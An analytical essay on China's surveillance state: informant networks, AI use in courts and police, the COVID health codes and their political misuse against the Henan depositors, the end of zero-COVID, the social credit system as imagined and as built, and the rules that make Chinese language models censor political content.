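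In *The Sentinel State*, Pei (2023) argues that Chinese surveillance depends on labour and organisation more than on technology. His main sources are yearbooks in which local governments and police bureaus report their own achievements. According to a Chinascope summary, he uses these to estimate that China had between 10.2 and 15.8 million informants during the 2010s, including taxi drivers, shop owners, teachers, cleaners and temple monks. Police also run their own spies, about 560,000 "special intelligence personnel" and between 830,000 and 1.2 million "eyes and ears", who work for neighbourhood officers.

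The formal security forces are small by comparison. In The Diplomat's interview *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei puts the uniformed police at about 2 million and the domestic security agency at about 100,000. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6% of the population. At that ratio, China would have 8.4 million. The Party can manage with far fewer because it has cells in villages, factories and neighbourhoods, and controls jobs and opportunities that people do not want to lose.

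Only about 3% of what ordinary informants report concerns people the Party regards as enemies, such as dissidents or followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The rest concerns possible trouble in society. Pei's figures for police spies come from a single police gazette from Shaanxi province. About 10% of these spies infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40% watch places such as railway stations and libraries, and half pass on whatever they hear. These figures may not hold for other provinces, and officials listing their achievements have a reason to count informants who report very little.

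Pei thinks people can evade the technology fairly easily. He tells Cheung that a mask or hat interferes with facial recognition and that foil keeps a phone from being located, whereas people don't know which of their colleagues are informants. The protests against COVID lockdowns in late 2022 suggest that he underrates the technology. Ryan and colleagues report that police traced protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, then visited them at home to warn them. Police may have traced them through their phones. Pei says that when someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai and turns on a phone, the Shanghai police know where that person is, which the Stasi could never have managed.

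*AI-tocracy* measures what extra facial recognition achieved in cities that already had police, Party cells and informants. Nobody has observed the same software working without them, so the paper does not settle whether organisation matters more than technology. Pei acknowledges in China Leadership Monitor that scholars still have a lot to learn about how the high-tech and human parts work together. The fall in police hiring suggests that software can replace some labour, but patrol officers are probably easier to replace than an informant whom neighbours trust.

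Pei's account of the system's origins supports the insecurity reading. In 1989 the army killed large numbers of people to end the protests around Tiananmen Square, which badly damaged the Party's reputation. Pei argues that the leaders built up preventive repression so that they would never have to use the army that way again. He estimates that mass surveillance programmes target between 0.76% and 0.91% of the population, or roughly 11 to 13 million people, which suggests that the Party is not trying to control everyone equally.

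The small number of targets could reflect whom the Party fears, or only how many people it can afford to watch. Local governments pay for 85% of domestic security, and many are short of money. Cameras are expensive to maintain and need constant cleaning because the country is dusty. Pei thinks a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of people who could become a threat might overwhelm the system. AI might eventually make surveillance much cheaper.

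### Language models in courts and police stations

Descriptions of newer systems need more caution. Ryan and colleagues warn that Chinese agencies and their suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the abilities they advertise may be marketing or propaganda.

Shanghai's 206 System is among the better documented because two academics studied it from the inside. The Party's commission for law enforcement ordered it in 2017, the AI company iFlyTek built it, and the city launched it in 2019. It pools case files from police, prosecutors and courts, checks the evidence, and advises on arrest, bail and detention. The academics found that its assessments used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but did not fully disclose its data, models or accuracy.

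Shanghai's prosecutors have also been training language models on legal documents since 2023, and they added a model from DeepSeek in March 2025. Prosecutors have to give reasons and fill in an approval form if they prefer probation when the model recommends prison, or want to drop a case when it recommends prosecution. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024 and convicted 99.7% of defendants, so AI can't make convictions much more likely. It could make leniency rarer, because it lets superiors see each time an official departs from the recommended punishment.

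This evidence does not strongly favour either reading. China has long had too few trained lawyers and too many cases, and a court in Shandong province adopted sentencing software in 2006 because its sentences varied widely. Courts in Brazil, a democracy with similar backlogs, have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs.

Most of the evidence on police use of language models comes from announcements. Many local bureaus said in 2025 that they had connected DeepSeek's models to their systems. One in Weiyuan County, Gansu, said its platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes police as still exploring such uses, along with report writing. Ryan and colleagues also judge that the use of generative AI in city brains is at an early stage.

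Work on AI for minority languages is further from routine use but is better evidence of motive. DeepSeek and other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because the market for them is small, so the state is funding development itself. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory in Beijing that builds models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. It aims to create a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics and moods online and give early warning of trouble. Ryan and colleagues say the government is already testing some tools of this kind, but companies still advertise for human censors who read Tibetan and Uyghur.

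The four groups number about 26 million people, under 2% of the population, according to Ryan and colleagues. Paying to monitor languages that companies ignore, in the name of "national stability", suggests that the Party worries about the people who speak them. But a government that already monitored Mandarin and wanted to close the remaining gaps would do the same. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce this year's law on ethnic unity, which forbids parents from teaching children ideas "not conducive to" it. This is a prediction about enforcement, so it doesn't show that a working system exists.

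Other products from 2026 have appeared mainly at trade fairs. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes cameras at a Beijing exhibition whose makers say they measure suspects' vital signs and "core motivation". At a fair in Jiangsu province, Tay (2026, *How to catch a baddie*) saw a robot dog that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it. Neither display shows that the products work or that police use them widely.

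The official view is that AI already makes China safer. In *AI-empowered safety*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, Ji (2026) calls AI a main driver of growing safety and notes that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025. A national figure for one year cannot show how much of that fall was due to AI. In *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus*, a study from the American think tank RAND, Mei (2026) instead describes AI's purpose as managing threats to the regime and warns that relying on it may create new weaknesses.

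Pei considers the system's biggest weakness to be that it watches known threats and cannot foresee new ones. At least one company, Geedge Networks, is working on that. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), from the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, examines leaked files from Geedge, which sells a commercial version of China's internet filter. According to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from Human Rights in China, Geedge is developing tools that combine people's internet activity, location and phone records to estimate their "political risk" before they have done anything in public. A frightened government would want such scores as much as one that sought total control. Where police used them first, and whether they went on to score everyone in cities that had been quiet for years, would be more revealing.

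## Health codes and the end of zero-COVID

Such scores would have a precedent. From early 2020 until December 2022, the state used phone apps called health codes to rate most people in China by their risk of infection, though not their politics, and the ratings determined where they could go. The apps were part of zero-COVID, the policy of stamping out every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. Thornton, in *Grid Meets Web*, considers the result the strictest social control in China since the Maoist era. The Party held this power for almost three years and then gave much of it up, so the episode is a test of what it does with digital control over nearly everyone's movements.

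### How the codes worked

Hangzhou and Shenzhen launched the first codes in February 2020 with the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and other cities followed within weeks. People opened the code inside Alipay or WeChat, the payment and messaging apps that most of them already had. The code was a square barcode in one of three colours. Green let the holder move freely, yellow meant seven days of quarantine at home and red meant 14, according to *China's Health Code* (Zhao, 2022). People with yellow or red codes then needed a series of negative tests to return to green.

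No law required anyone to install the app, but it was hard to live without it. Neighbourhood workers and guards checked codes at stations, markets and offices, and the gates of some housing compounds opened only for residents with a green code. A traveller whose code turned red could be unable to board a train home.

The health code software linked people's health declarations to their national identity numbers. It added where they had been, using transport records, phone masts and the barcodes they scanned when entering buildings. Local governments supplied data on confirmed cases, population density and the number of people passing through each place. Thornton contrasts this with the Google and Apple system used elsewhere, which used Bluetooth to warn people that they had probably been near an infected person. The Chinese codes worked mainly by restricting movement and rated people partly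 on the places they had visited.

Local governments also set the rules. Human Rights Watch (2020) found that Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, published seven criteria for a red code, including "belonging to groups relevant to the epidemic". Cities and districts filled in the details. Alibaba and Tencent told Fortune (2020) that they only hosted the apps and did not know how officials assigned the colours. In 2022 a Chinese news outlet compared the triggers for a yellow code in 98 places and could find no clear guidelines. Many cities refused to recognise each other's codes, and some people had to carry six. An official in Hangzhou's data bureau explained that local departments did not want to share data that gave them power.

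Some of the health codes' design went beyond public health. Thornton cites a 2020 New York Times analysis that found the Hangzhou app sent each user's location and an identifying number to a police server. In September 2020 the city of Suzhou tested a "civilization code" that would score residents on things like traffic behaviour and volunteering, and give high scorers priority for public services. It ended the test after three days of furious criticism online. The plan fits the unlimited-control reading because behaviour such as littering does not threaten the Party, but a government that cared only about control would not have retreated so quickly.

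### The Henan depositors

In April 2022, several rural banks in the central Chinese province of Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their money. Depositors protested in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in late May, and many planned to gather there again on 13 June. Some told Luo (2022) that their health codes had been green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station. Others' codes turned red while they were still planning to travel, according to Caixin's *Red Flag in Henan’s Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022).

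The depositors complained on social media and saw that the same thing had happened to many others with frozen accounts. The story caused an outcry, and even Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, warned that such misuse could undermine the legitimacy of the COVID controls. The city's discipline inspectors opened an investigation four days after the planned protest and published their findings on 22 June. According to the official account in China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, officials had turned 1,317 depositors' codes red. Of these depositors, 446 had scanned a venue code in Henan and 871 were not in the province.

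The order came from Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, who ran the "social governance" department of the city's epidemic command centre. Feng was also a senior official on the Party commission that oversees the police and courts. Two other officials and a manager at a city data company carried out the order. Feng lost his Party and government posts, and Zhang was demoted and given a serious warning. The other three received demerits.

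Depositors reported red codes again in July, after the punishment, according to the news site Sixth Tone. Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* found no explanation. Several thousand depositors still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where police and a crowd of men in white shirts beat many of them, putting dozens in hospital.

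Nothing in the findings suggests that Beijing ordered the red codes. City officials responsible for preventing protests used a tool they already had, as the insecurity reading would predict. But the case also shows how easily officials could turn a health measure against people who only wanted their savings back. The inspectors called this a typical abuse of power that had damaged the standing of the code rules. The penalties may have deterred others. These officials may also have been caught only because they gave red codes to more than a thousand people at once, since a single dissident would have found it much harder to prove the abuse.

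### From the Urumqi fire to the reopening

By the autumn of 2022 China was struggling to contain Omicron, a much more infectious variant. Xi secured a third term at the Party congress in October, and on 10 November the leadership approved twenty measures that loosened the rules, shortening quarantine and replacing city-wide lockdowns with narrower ones. Cases rose, and Xi hesitated. *How China's new No.2 hastened the end of Xi's zero-COVID policy* (Zhu, Yew and Tham, 2023) drew on interviews with more than half a dozen people who knew of the discussions. The sources said that in mid-November Xi ordered officials to carry out zero-COVID "unswervingly", and some cities tightened their controls again.

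On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, in Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown measures had kept the victims from escaping. Residents protested in the streets, and over the following weekend the protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere. ChinaFile's *China in Protest* (2022) describes crowds in Shanghai demanding an end to zero-COVID and calling on Xi and the Party to step down. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that thousands of people took part, and the Polish research institute PISM reported an unofficial count of 24 cities with protests.

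The policy then ended within days. On 27 November the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, promised in an authoritative front-page column to maintain zero-COVID. The next day the column did not mention it. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, infers from this and other clues that Xi decided to end the policy at an unannounced emergency meeting on 27 November. On 30 November the vice-premier in charge of the pandemic hinted at a change, and Guangzhou lifted many of its lockdowns. On 7 December, 13 days after the fire, the government ended mass testing, most lockdowns and most health code checks. Care homes, clinics and schools could still ask for a code, according to the official summary on China Services Info.

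### Protest, money and the virus

The timing suggests that the protests may have brought about the end of zero-COVID. Yanzhong Huang, a global health specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CNN (2022) that only the protests could explain why leaders suddenly abandoned controls they had just been tightening. Two of Zhu and colleagues' sources said that the leaders considered the protesters a greater political risk than letting the virus spread.

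But the leaders had started planning to reopen before the protests began. In late October Wang Huning, a member of the Party's top committee, asked medical experts how many people would die in the worst case and told them to draw up plans for reopening at different speeds. The leaders aimed to loosen controls gradually from late 2022 and declare a return to normal in March 2023. Li Qiang, who had just become the Party's second-ranking leader, pushed to reopen sooner. The Diplomat's *Decoding China’s COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023) also places the shift before the protests, in early November.

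Local governments were also running out of money. Pei calculates that zero-COVID added about 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) to public health spending in 2022, and local governments paid most of it while their income from land sales was collapsing. An official who ran a Beijing sub-district of more than 100,000 people told Zhu and colleagues that it could no longer pay testing companies and security firms. The official said they had not set out to relax the policy but were "simply not able to enforce" it. Even with health codes on phones, controlling movement still required paying people to stand at doors.

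Infections were also growing despite the controls. Goldberg, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from ‘zero-COVID’*, fitted a model of the epidemic to official case counts up to 11 November and a large survey from late December. They estimate that in the last two weeks before the first easing, each infected person infected an average of 1.57 others, and cases doubled every 4.7 days. An outbreak shrinks only if that number is below 1. After the full exit it was about 3.13, so the restrictions had roughly halved transmission, but shrinking the outbreak required a cut of more than two-thirds. By 7 December there were about a million new infections a day.

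The estimate relies on case counts that some officials were falsifying. One disease-control official in a large city told Zhu and colleagues about cutting the reported numbers by up to 50%. Hiding a constant share of cases would not change the growth rate, and if officials hid a larger share as cases rose, the true growth was even faster. Either way, the old controls were failing. The Party could have tried harsher ones, such as the two-month lockdown it had imposed on Shanghai's 25 million people that spring, but local governments could hardly have afforded to do that across the country.

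Pei concludes that zero-COVID ended mainly because of its cost, its failure to contain Omicron, and the end of the Party congress, which the leaders had not wanted an outbreak to spoil. He thinks the protests affected the timing and turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. This seems right, though Xi's hesitation in November leaves some doubt about whether the gradual plan would have survived. The protests probably brought the end forward by weeks or a few months. The sudden exit led to more deaths because the government had not prepared hospitals or vaccinated enough old people. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths by mid-January, whereas Goldberg and colleagues would expect between 1.3 and 2.6 million deaths.

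Leaders who accept that risk to calm a protest are worried about their hold on power, which favours the insecurity reading. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) see the reversal as part of a wider pattern in which the state abruptly loosens controls after they catch too many innocent people and provoke a backlash.

### Tracing the protesters

The Party gave the protesters most of what they had asked for but still arrested some of them. On 28 November its new security chief told police and courts to strike hard against "hostile forces". Police combined phone records, facial recognition and informants to find people who had been on the streets. One masked protester in Beijing changed his jacket to lose the plainclothes officers who seemed to be following him. Police rang him the next day and said they had detected his phone near the protest, according to interviews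 carried by Deccan Herald. Three officers were at his door 20 minutes later, although he had not told them where he lived. Police had probably detected his phone with small boxes that imitate a phone mast and record every phone that connects.

He got a warning, as most protesters did. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who advised protesters, told AFP (2022) that the Beijing police may also have used health code scans to identify people. If so, this was a second political use of the codes, and harder to notice than turning them red.

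The more serious arrests came later and in secret. Beijing police held Cao Zhixin, an editor, and five friends for 24 hours over a vigil for the victims of the fire, then released them. Global Voices (2023) reports that the friends began to disappear on 18 December, 11 days after the reopening. Before police took her too, Cao recorded a video asking the world not to forget them, to be released if she was detained. NPR (2023) confirmed eight arrests. Radio Free Asia's *Dozens of young people detained over November's 'white paper' protests* cites a source who said at least 40 people were missing after the Beijing protest alone.

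The lockdowns had ended by the time of the arrests, so nobody was protesting against them any more. A party that wanted only to end the unrest could have stopped at warnings. But the crowds had also called for Xi to go, and leaders who feared a repeat would want to identify the organisers and frighten everyone else. The arrests are about as likely under either reading.

### What happened to the apps and the data

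The government switched off its national travel-tracking app on 13 December 2022, but many city and provincial health codes stayed in use, according to DW's *China ends use of COVID travel tracking app*. The three state telecom companies promised to delete the travel data. In February 2023, the southern province of Guangdong said it had destroyed its health code data, according to the South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code data*. Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, deleted a billion records in March and invited an outside auditor and a notary to watch.

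Few other places followed, and Thornton finds that many local governments were adapting the technology to new uses. Shanghai removed the COVID rating from its app and kept nearly everything else. Guangdong's police had already introduced a residence code, which links a person's identity number and address to a barcode that gives access to libraries, museums and hospitals. Thornton points out that officials could easily use it to keep unwanted people out. Deletion also left a great deal of data in place, because the authorities had held some of it before the pandemic. Test results and venue scans were new, according to Yicai Global's *Experts Suggest Destroying Privacy-Related Data as China Ditches Health Code*.

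A year later, during a wave of respiratory infections, people in Sichuan and Guangdong posted that the health code was back. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete news report probing return of COVID tracking* (2023) reports that censors removed a Chinese news article investigating these claims. The deletion shows that the subject was sensitive but does not confirm that anyone had to use the code again.

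### Why not keep the checks?

In December 2022, the Party dropped most health-code checks nationwide in a single announcement. It had an unusual opportunity to keep them, because people already had the app on their phones and had spent nearly three years showing it at doors. In a 2020 survey of almost 6,000 people, more than 90% had expressed high confidence in the system. The Party could have given crime or influenza as the reason for continuing the checks. Its decision to drop them is somewhat hard to explain if it wants as much control as its means allow.

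Race proponents can reply that the codes had lost their purpose. Once nearly everyone had caught the virus, officials could learn nothing useful about infection from a red code, and local governments did not have the money to enforce it. Public anger had also made the checks dangerous to keep. A government that wanted total control might still have dropped the codes for these reasons and waited for a cheaper method.

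If the probability of dropping the checks was 0.8 under the insecurity reading and 0.5 under the unlimited-control reading, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, and a 50% belief in unlimited control would fall to 38%. Even that may be too large a drop, because the police lost little. They could still find a masked man through his phone within a day, and they had built that capacity before the pandemic. The Party did give up the power to stop almost anyone from travelling, which is most useful against crowds that have not yet gathered. It had used that power openly against the Henan depositors, but several thousand of them turned up anyway.

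## The social credit system as described and as built

The health codes are the closest China has come to rating nearly everyone and letting the rating decide what they may do. China's social credit system consists mainly of blacklists and business records, and it depends on clerks far more than on AI. China has no single score for every citizen, although many people abroad believe that an AI calculates one from camera footage, purchases and online posts, and that this score determines who may travel, borrow money or get a good job.

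### How the story of the score spread

In June 2014 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*. Some Western coverage treated it as a plan to score citizens. Techdirt's *The Great Database of China* described a national database of citizens' ratings and quoted Rogier Creemers, the scholar who had translated the plan, as saying that people "might need a certain score to get a specific job".

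The next year, a private company affiliated with Alibaba launched a real score, Sesame Credit, which gave users a three-digit number based partly on their shopping. Friends' scores made up 5% of it, and one executive suggested that people who bought beer might be less trustworthy than people who bought nappies. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, the central bank refused Sesame Credit a licence in 2017, and the score survives as a voluntary scheme with little purpose. A foreign reader could easily have confused the company's score with the government's plan.

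Some accounts then mistook the plan's end date for a launch date. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), following a story in Wired UK, reported that China would start rating its citizens' trustworthiness in 2020. *Constructing a Data-Driven Society*, a 2018 scholarly article, predicted full deployment on 1.4 billion people by then. *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System* (China Digital Times, January 2018) noted that Daum, of Yale Law School, was already correcting such errors. Later that year Mike Pence, then the American vice-president, called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", a line The Wire China describes as famous. Brussee's *China's social credit score* collects similar statements from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including a claim that the state re-educates anyone whose score falls to 950.

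The score also featured in arguments about the dangers of AI. *From datafication to data state* warns that social credit may turn China into a "data state", and urges citizens of democracies to halt the spread of similar monitoring at home. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed banning AI systems that rate people's trustworthiness by their social behaviour. China backed a UN pledge against AI social scoring, which Brussee thinks must have baffled people who believed the myth. In *Untrustworthy*, Daum objects that Reijers's definition of social credit systems, based on surveillance, all-round scores and game-like rewards and punishments, describes neither Chinese law nor Chinese practice.

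If the social credit system as described is imaginary, a warning that uses it to show what AI could do in any country can still hold, but a forecast about the Party based on it fails unless the Party at least tried to build such a system.

### Fraud, bad debts and a moral crisis

The social credit system began with a proposal from Huang Wenyun, a Shenzhen entrepreneur who faced cheap counterfeits of her educational toys. In 1999 she toured eight American cities, then wrote to the premier, Zhu Rongji, to propose a credit rating system like those she had seen. Zhu approved, and Huang paid 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) for a research group whose members included the sociologist Lin Junyue. In 2002 the leadership announced that it would build a social credit system.

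China then had little credit reporting and weak enforcement of its commercial laws. A 2007 State Council document reflected these concerns, citing fraud, tax evasion, product piracy and borrowers who dodged their debts, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The 2014 plan was much broader, covering honesty in government, business, society and the courts. *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025) describes the plan as a response to a perceived moral crisis in every part of society.

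Neither reading of the Party's repression fully explains this history. A government that neither feared for its power nor wanted total control would still have had reason to pursue companies that sold fake medicine. The extension to personal morality looks more like a wish for control, but according to Brussee, the main blueprints did not propose scoring individuals on a large scale. The State Council did not say it would explore a "personal integrity score management system" until late 2016.

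### Blacklists and shared records

*Rule of Trust* (2018) identifies four mechanisms in the system: gathering information, sharing it, labelling people, and joint sanctions. In practice, a regulator or court records a violation under a person's identity number or a company's registration code. It puts serious offenders on a blacklist and sends the list to other agencies, which add their own penalties. A company that sold tainted food might have trouble getting permission to trade securities.

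The Supreme People's Court runs the most powerful blacklist, for people who defy court judgments, usually by not paying what they owe. People on it may not travel by plane, buy property or send their children to private schools, and some lists also bar people from high-speed trains. Courts put nearly 13 million people on this list between 2013 and the end of 2018. The China Story gives a more recent figure of about nine million, or 0.6% of the population. Daum notes that the travel bans are essentially unique to the courts' list, so the penalty foreigners most often associate with a low score is a punishment for defying a court judgment.

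The list can be harsh. Courts have blacklisted companies over unpaid fines of just 500 yuan (about $70) and banned their executives from flying or leaving the country. Some local governments broadcast defaulters' personal details, and developers have made apps that show users whether a defaulter is nearby. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the German research institute MERICS, reports that some state schools refused places to children whose parents were on the list.

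Most of the system concerns companies. Regulators track their licences, fines and violations, and increasingly use the records to decide which companies to inspect. Under the State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), agencies will generally grade companies from A to D at least once a year. Companies can appeal, and can apply to have old violations removed.

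Sharing the records has been much harder than the plan assumed. A national platform has drawn on 46 agencies since 2015, but MERICS found that only 10% to 25% of the entries in specialised blacklists reached the central databases. An official in Shandong province complained that many departments kept their data on paper and would have had to type it in. The ratings could also be useless. Zhejiang, which has one of the most advanced systems for rating companies, rated 90% of 531 listed firms good or excellent and only six poor. Alibaba received the highest possible score despite its monopolistic behaviour.

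### A city with 389 rules

Some cities did score their residents. Sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied "Meritown", their name for a city of a million people in north-eastern China that officials considered a national model. They analysed the city's 2019 scoring regulation and 45 other policy documents, did fieldwork between 2019 and 2022, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, summarises their work.

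Every adult in Meritown started with 1,000 points. Banks, traffic police and other agencies supplied data, and neighbourhood committees reported everyday behaviour such as how people disposed of rubbish. The regulation contained 389 rules, 124 that rewarded behaviour and 265 that punished it. People were placed in eight classes, from AAA to D, based on their points. The top classes got perks such as cheaper heating, and the bottom classes faced police monitoring. Because the rules ignored intent and context, the 50 points earned for 300 hours of volunteering could cancel out the 50-point penalty for abusing a family member.

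Liu and Rona-Tas checked the punishable acts against legal databases and found that existing laws and regulations already covered 66% of them. The city used the remaining rules, about 90 of them, to punish people for things no law forbade. Officials could also change the rules quickly. During the pandemic, they took ten points from people who did not wear masks and gave 100 to people who helped with disease control.

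Residents who committed any of 71 severe offences dropped to a lower class at once, regardless of their points. Existing law already covered 83% of these offences, but political offences were the largest group, at a quarter of the total. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning, or taking a complaint to the authorities, which is legal but which local officials often discourage. These rules support the insecurity reading, at least for the officials who wrote them. The rules on rubbish and family life applied to people who threatened nobody, as the unlimited-control reading predicts.

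The city watched its own employees more closely than ordinary residents. It penalised them for playing cards at work or being rude to the public, and took 20 points from state school teachers who gave private lessons. From 2020 public servants had to volunteer every year to remain eligible for promotion. They also had more ways to earn points. Rural residents did worst, because 28% of the penalties but only 6% of the opportunities for reward applied to them.

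Meritown was far from typical. Liu and Rona-Tas chose it because its scheme covered the widest range of behaviour in the country, and SCCEI counts only 19 such schemes among about 330 cities. Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, studied 62 pilot projects and found that by 2022 only half were developed enough to track individuals as well as companies. Most of the people she surveyed didn't know the systems existed. She suspects that many local governments were mainly showing their superiors that they were doing something.

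### Beijing reins in the cities

The best-known scheme was in Rongcheng, a coastal town in Shandong. It took five points from residents for jaywalking, ten for an extravagant wedding and 50 for spreading negative information on WeChat. Chinese legal scholars objected that it punished people for legal behaviour, and official media criticised several of the pilots. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency in charge of social credit, ordered cities to use points only for rewards. At the end of 2020 the central government restricted blacklists to serious violations and required a legal basis for penalties. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and dropped the penalties. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about the points any more.

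In March 2025 the Party and the State Council issued *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, guidelines containing 23 measures. Local governments may still rate individuals, but only to help decide who gets rewards, and they may not use private information or anything unrelated to credit. Penalties that take away people's rights need a basis in law or regulation. The State Council presented the measures mainly as a way to build a single national market. But the leadership also ordered new blacklists for property, the internet, recruitment and energy contracts, and told agencies to share records by default.

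In April 2026 the planning agency set further limits by issuing new national lists of 13 categories of information that agencies may record and 14 penalties they may impose, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). The State Council has also told ministries to find and shut down unauthorised local company ratings by the end of 2026.

A national law would settle more of this, but it has stalled. The planning agency published a draft in November 2022, which Daum called a "Franken-law" because it stitched together unrelated subjects, from debt to morality. The 2025 guidelines included a call to enact a law, but NPC Observer, which tracks Chinese legislation, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026 (*Social Credit System Development Law*). The legislative plan of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), revised in April, lists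 34 bills for review and others in preparation, but not the social credit law.

Cities have continued to pass their own social credit regulations. In July 2026 the legislature of Liaoning, a north-eastern province, approved the Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee's *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulations* (2026). The regulations define social credit as acting in good faith and meeting legal or contractual duties in social and economic life. They apply to individuals as well as companies, and name the leadership of the Party committee as the first principle.

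### Punishment for breaking bad laws

Regulations like Chaoyang's show why Beijing's demand for a legal basis offers only modest protection. Local regulations count as a legal basis, and the legislatures that pass them answer to the same Party as the police. Under the 2025 guidelines, a policy document from the Party leadership is enough to establish a blacklist in a new field, though not to take away rights. Agencies, rather than courts, decide who goes on most of the lists. Clement Yongxi Chen, a law lecturer at the Australian National University, argues that by writing the vague idea of trustworthiness into so many laws, the state has given the Party a tool it can use whenever convenient.

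A system that only enforced existing law could still be repressive, because China's laws include its censorship rules. MERICS reports that officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum. The city of Suining reportedly took points from people for petitioning the government and for online comments. Beijing has stopped cities from using points this way, but it has not stopped them from punishing petitioners in other ways.

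The new internet blacklist could affect journalists. The 2025 guidelines provide for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and "self-media", the Chinese term for people who publish through their own online accounts, and leave ministries to write the blacklisting criteria. If those criteria include spreading rumours, the authorities could use the list against independent reporting. If they cover only fraud and fake advertising, the list would be ordinary consumer protection.

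The original ambition hasn't entirely disappeared. *Does China Have a Social Credit System?* quotes Lin Junyue, the sociologist from Huang's research group, as saying of social credit in 2016 that "it's in every corner of every business and household, recording data". In *The Future of a Smart Society with Chinese Marxist-Leninist Characteristics*, Backer (2025) interprets the new guidelines as a more cautious way to pursue the 2014 goals, which he thinks have not shrunk. So the foreign critics were wrong about what China had built, but they did not invent the idea of recording and correcting everyone's conduct.

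### Why practice fell short of the plan

Much of the shortfall came from a lack of capacity. Agencies held on to their data, local governments had little money for the work, and nobody settled what "credit" meant. When researchers asked local officials about the system in 2019, the officials hoped the researchers could explain it to them. Language models could now transcribe Shandong's paper records, but they could not make a reluctant department hand them over. If incapacity were the whole explanation, the gap would be weak evidence of what the Party wanted, because leaders who wanted total control would have faced the same obstacles.

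But incapacity cannot explain why Beijing curbed the schemes that worked. Rongcheng had a functioning score, with penalties, for each of its 738,000 residents. The central government could have told other cities to copy it, but instead made rules that reduced it to something like an airline loyalty programme. It began doing so in peacetime, before the pandemic and without mass protests against scoring. China's leaders gave way to law professors over points for jaywalking, so they do not seem to want all the control they can get.

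Race proponents can reasonably reply that Beijing was disciplining its cities rather than restraining itself. It took away local officials' freedom to invent punishments while keeping the court blacklist and adding new lists of its own. It also had better ways to deal with opponents. Brussee asks why Beijing would bother to score a population that mostly behaves well when it can use covert tools against the dissidents it worries about. That is a good argument against expecting a universal score, but it also means the Party lost very little by giving up the scores.

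The retreat is therefore only weak evidence about motive. If it was four-fifths as likely under the unlimited-control reading as under the insecurity reading, someone who started at even odds should lower their belief in unlimited control from 50% to 44%. A universal score with real penalties, imposed on a quiet population over the objections of China's own lawyers, would have been strong evidence for unlimited control, and many people who cite social credit believe China built such a system.

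## Censorship rules for Chinese language models

China's government regulated language models, the programs behind chatbots, faster than it had regulated social credit. It issued binding rules in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT appeared, and has since added detailed tests. The resulting censorship is unusually easy to study because researchers can ask a Chinese model the same question a hundred times, change a detail such as the name of a city, and see whether the answer changes.

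### What the rules require

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They require companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. They also ban terrorist propaganda, obscenity and false information. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there.

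A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state before releasing a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). The paper reports that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process and audits how models respond to politically sensitive questions.

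After release, if a model produces illegal content, the company must also stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. If the company discovers users doing something illegal, it must act against them, keep the records and report them to the authorities. The regulator can suspend a service that refuses to correct violations, and it can have foreign services blocked if they don't follow the rules.

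A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), contains the technical detail and has been in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk, which broadly follow the headings of the 2023 measures: banned political and social content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of others' rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. At least 90% of a sample of a model's output must be free of all 31.

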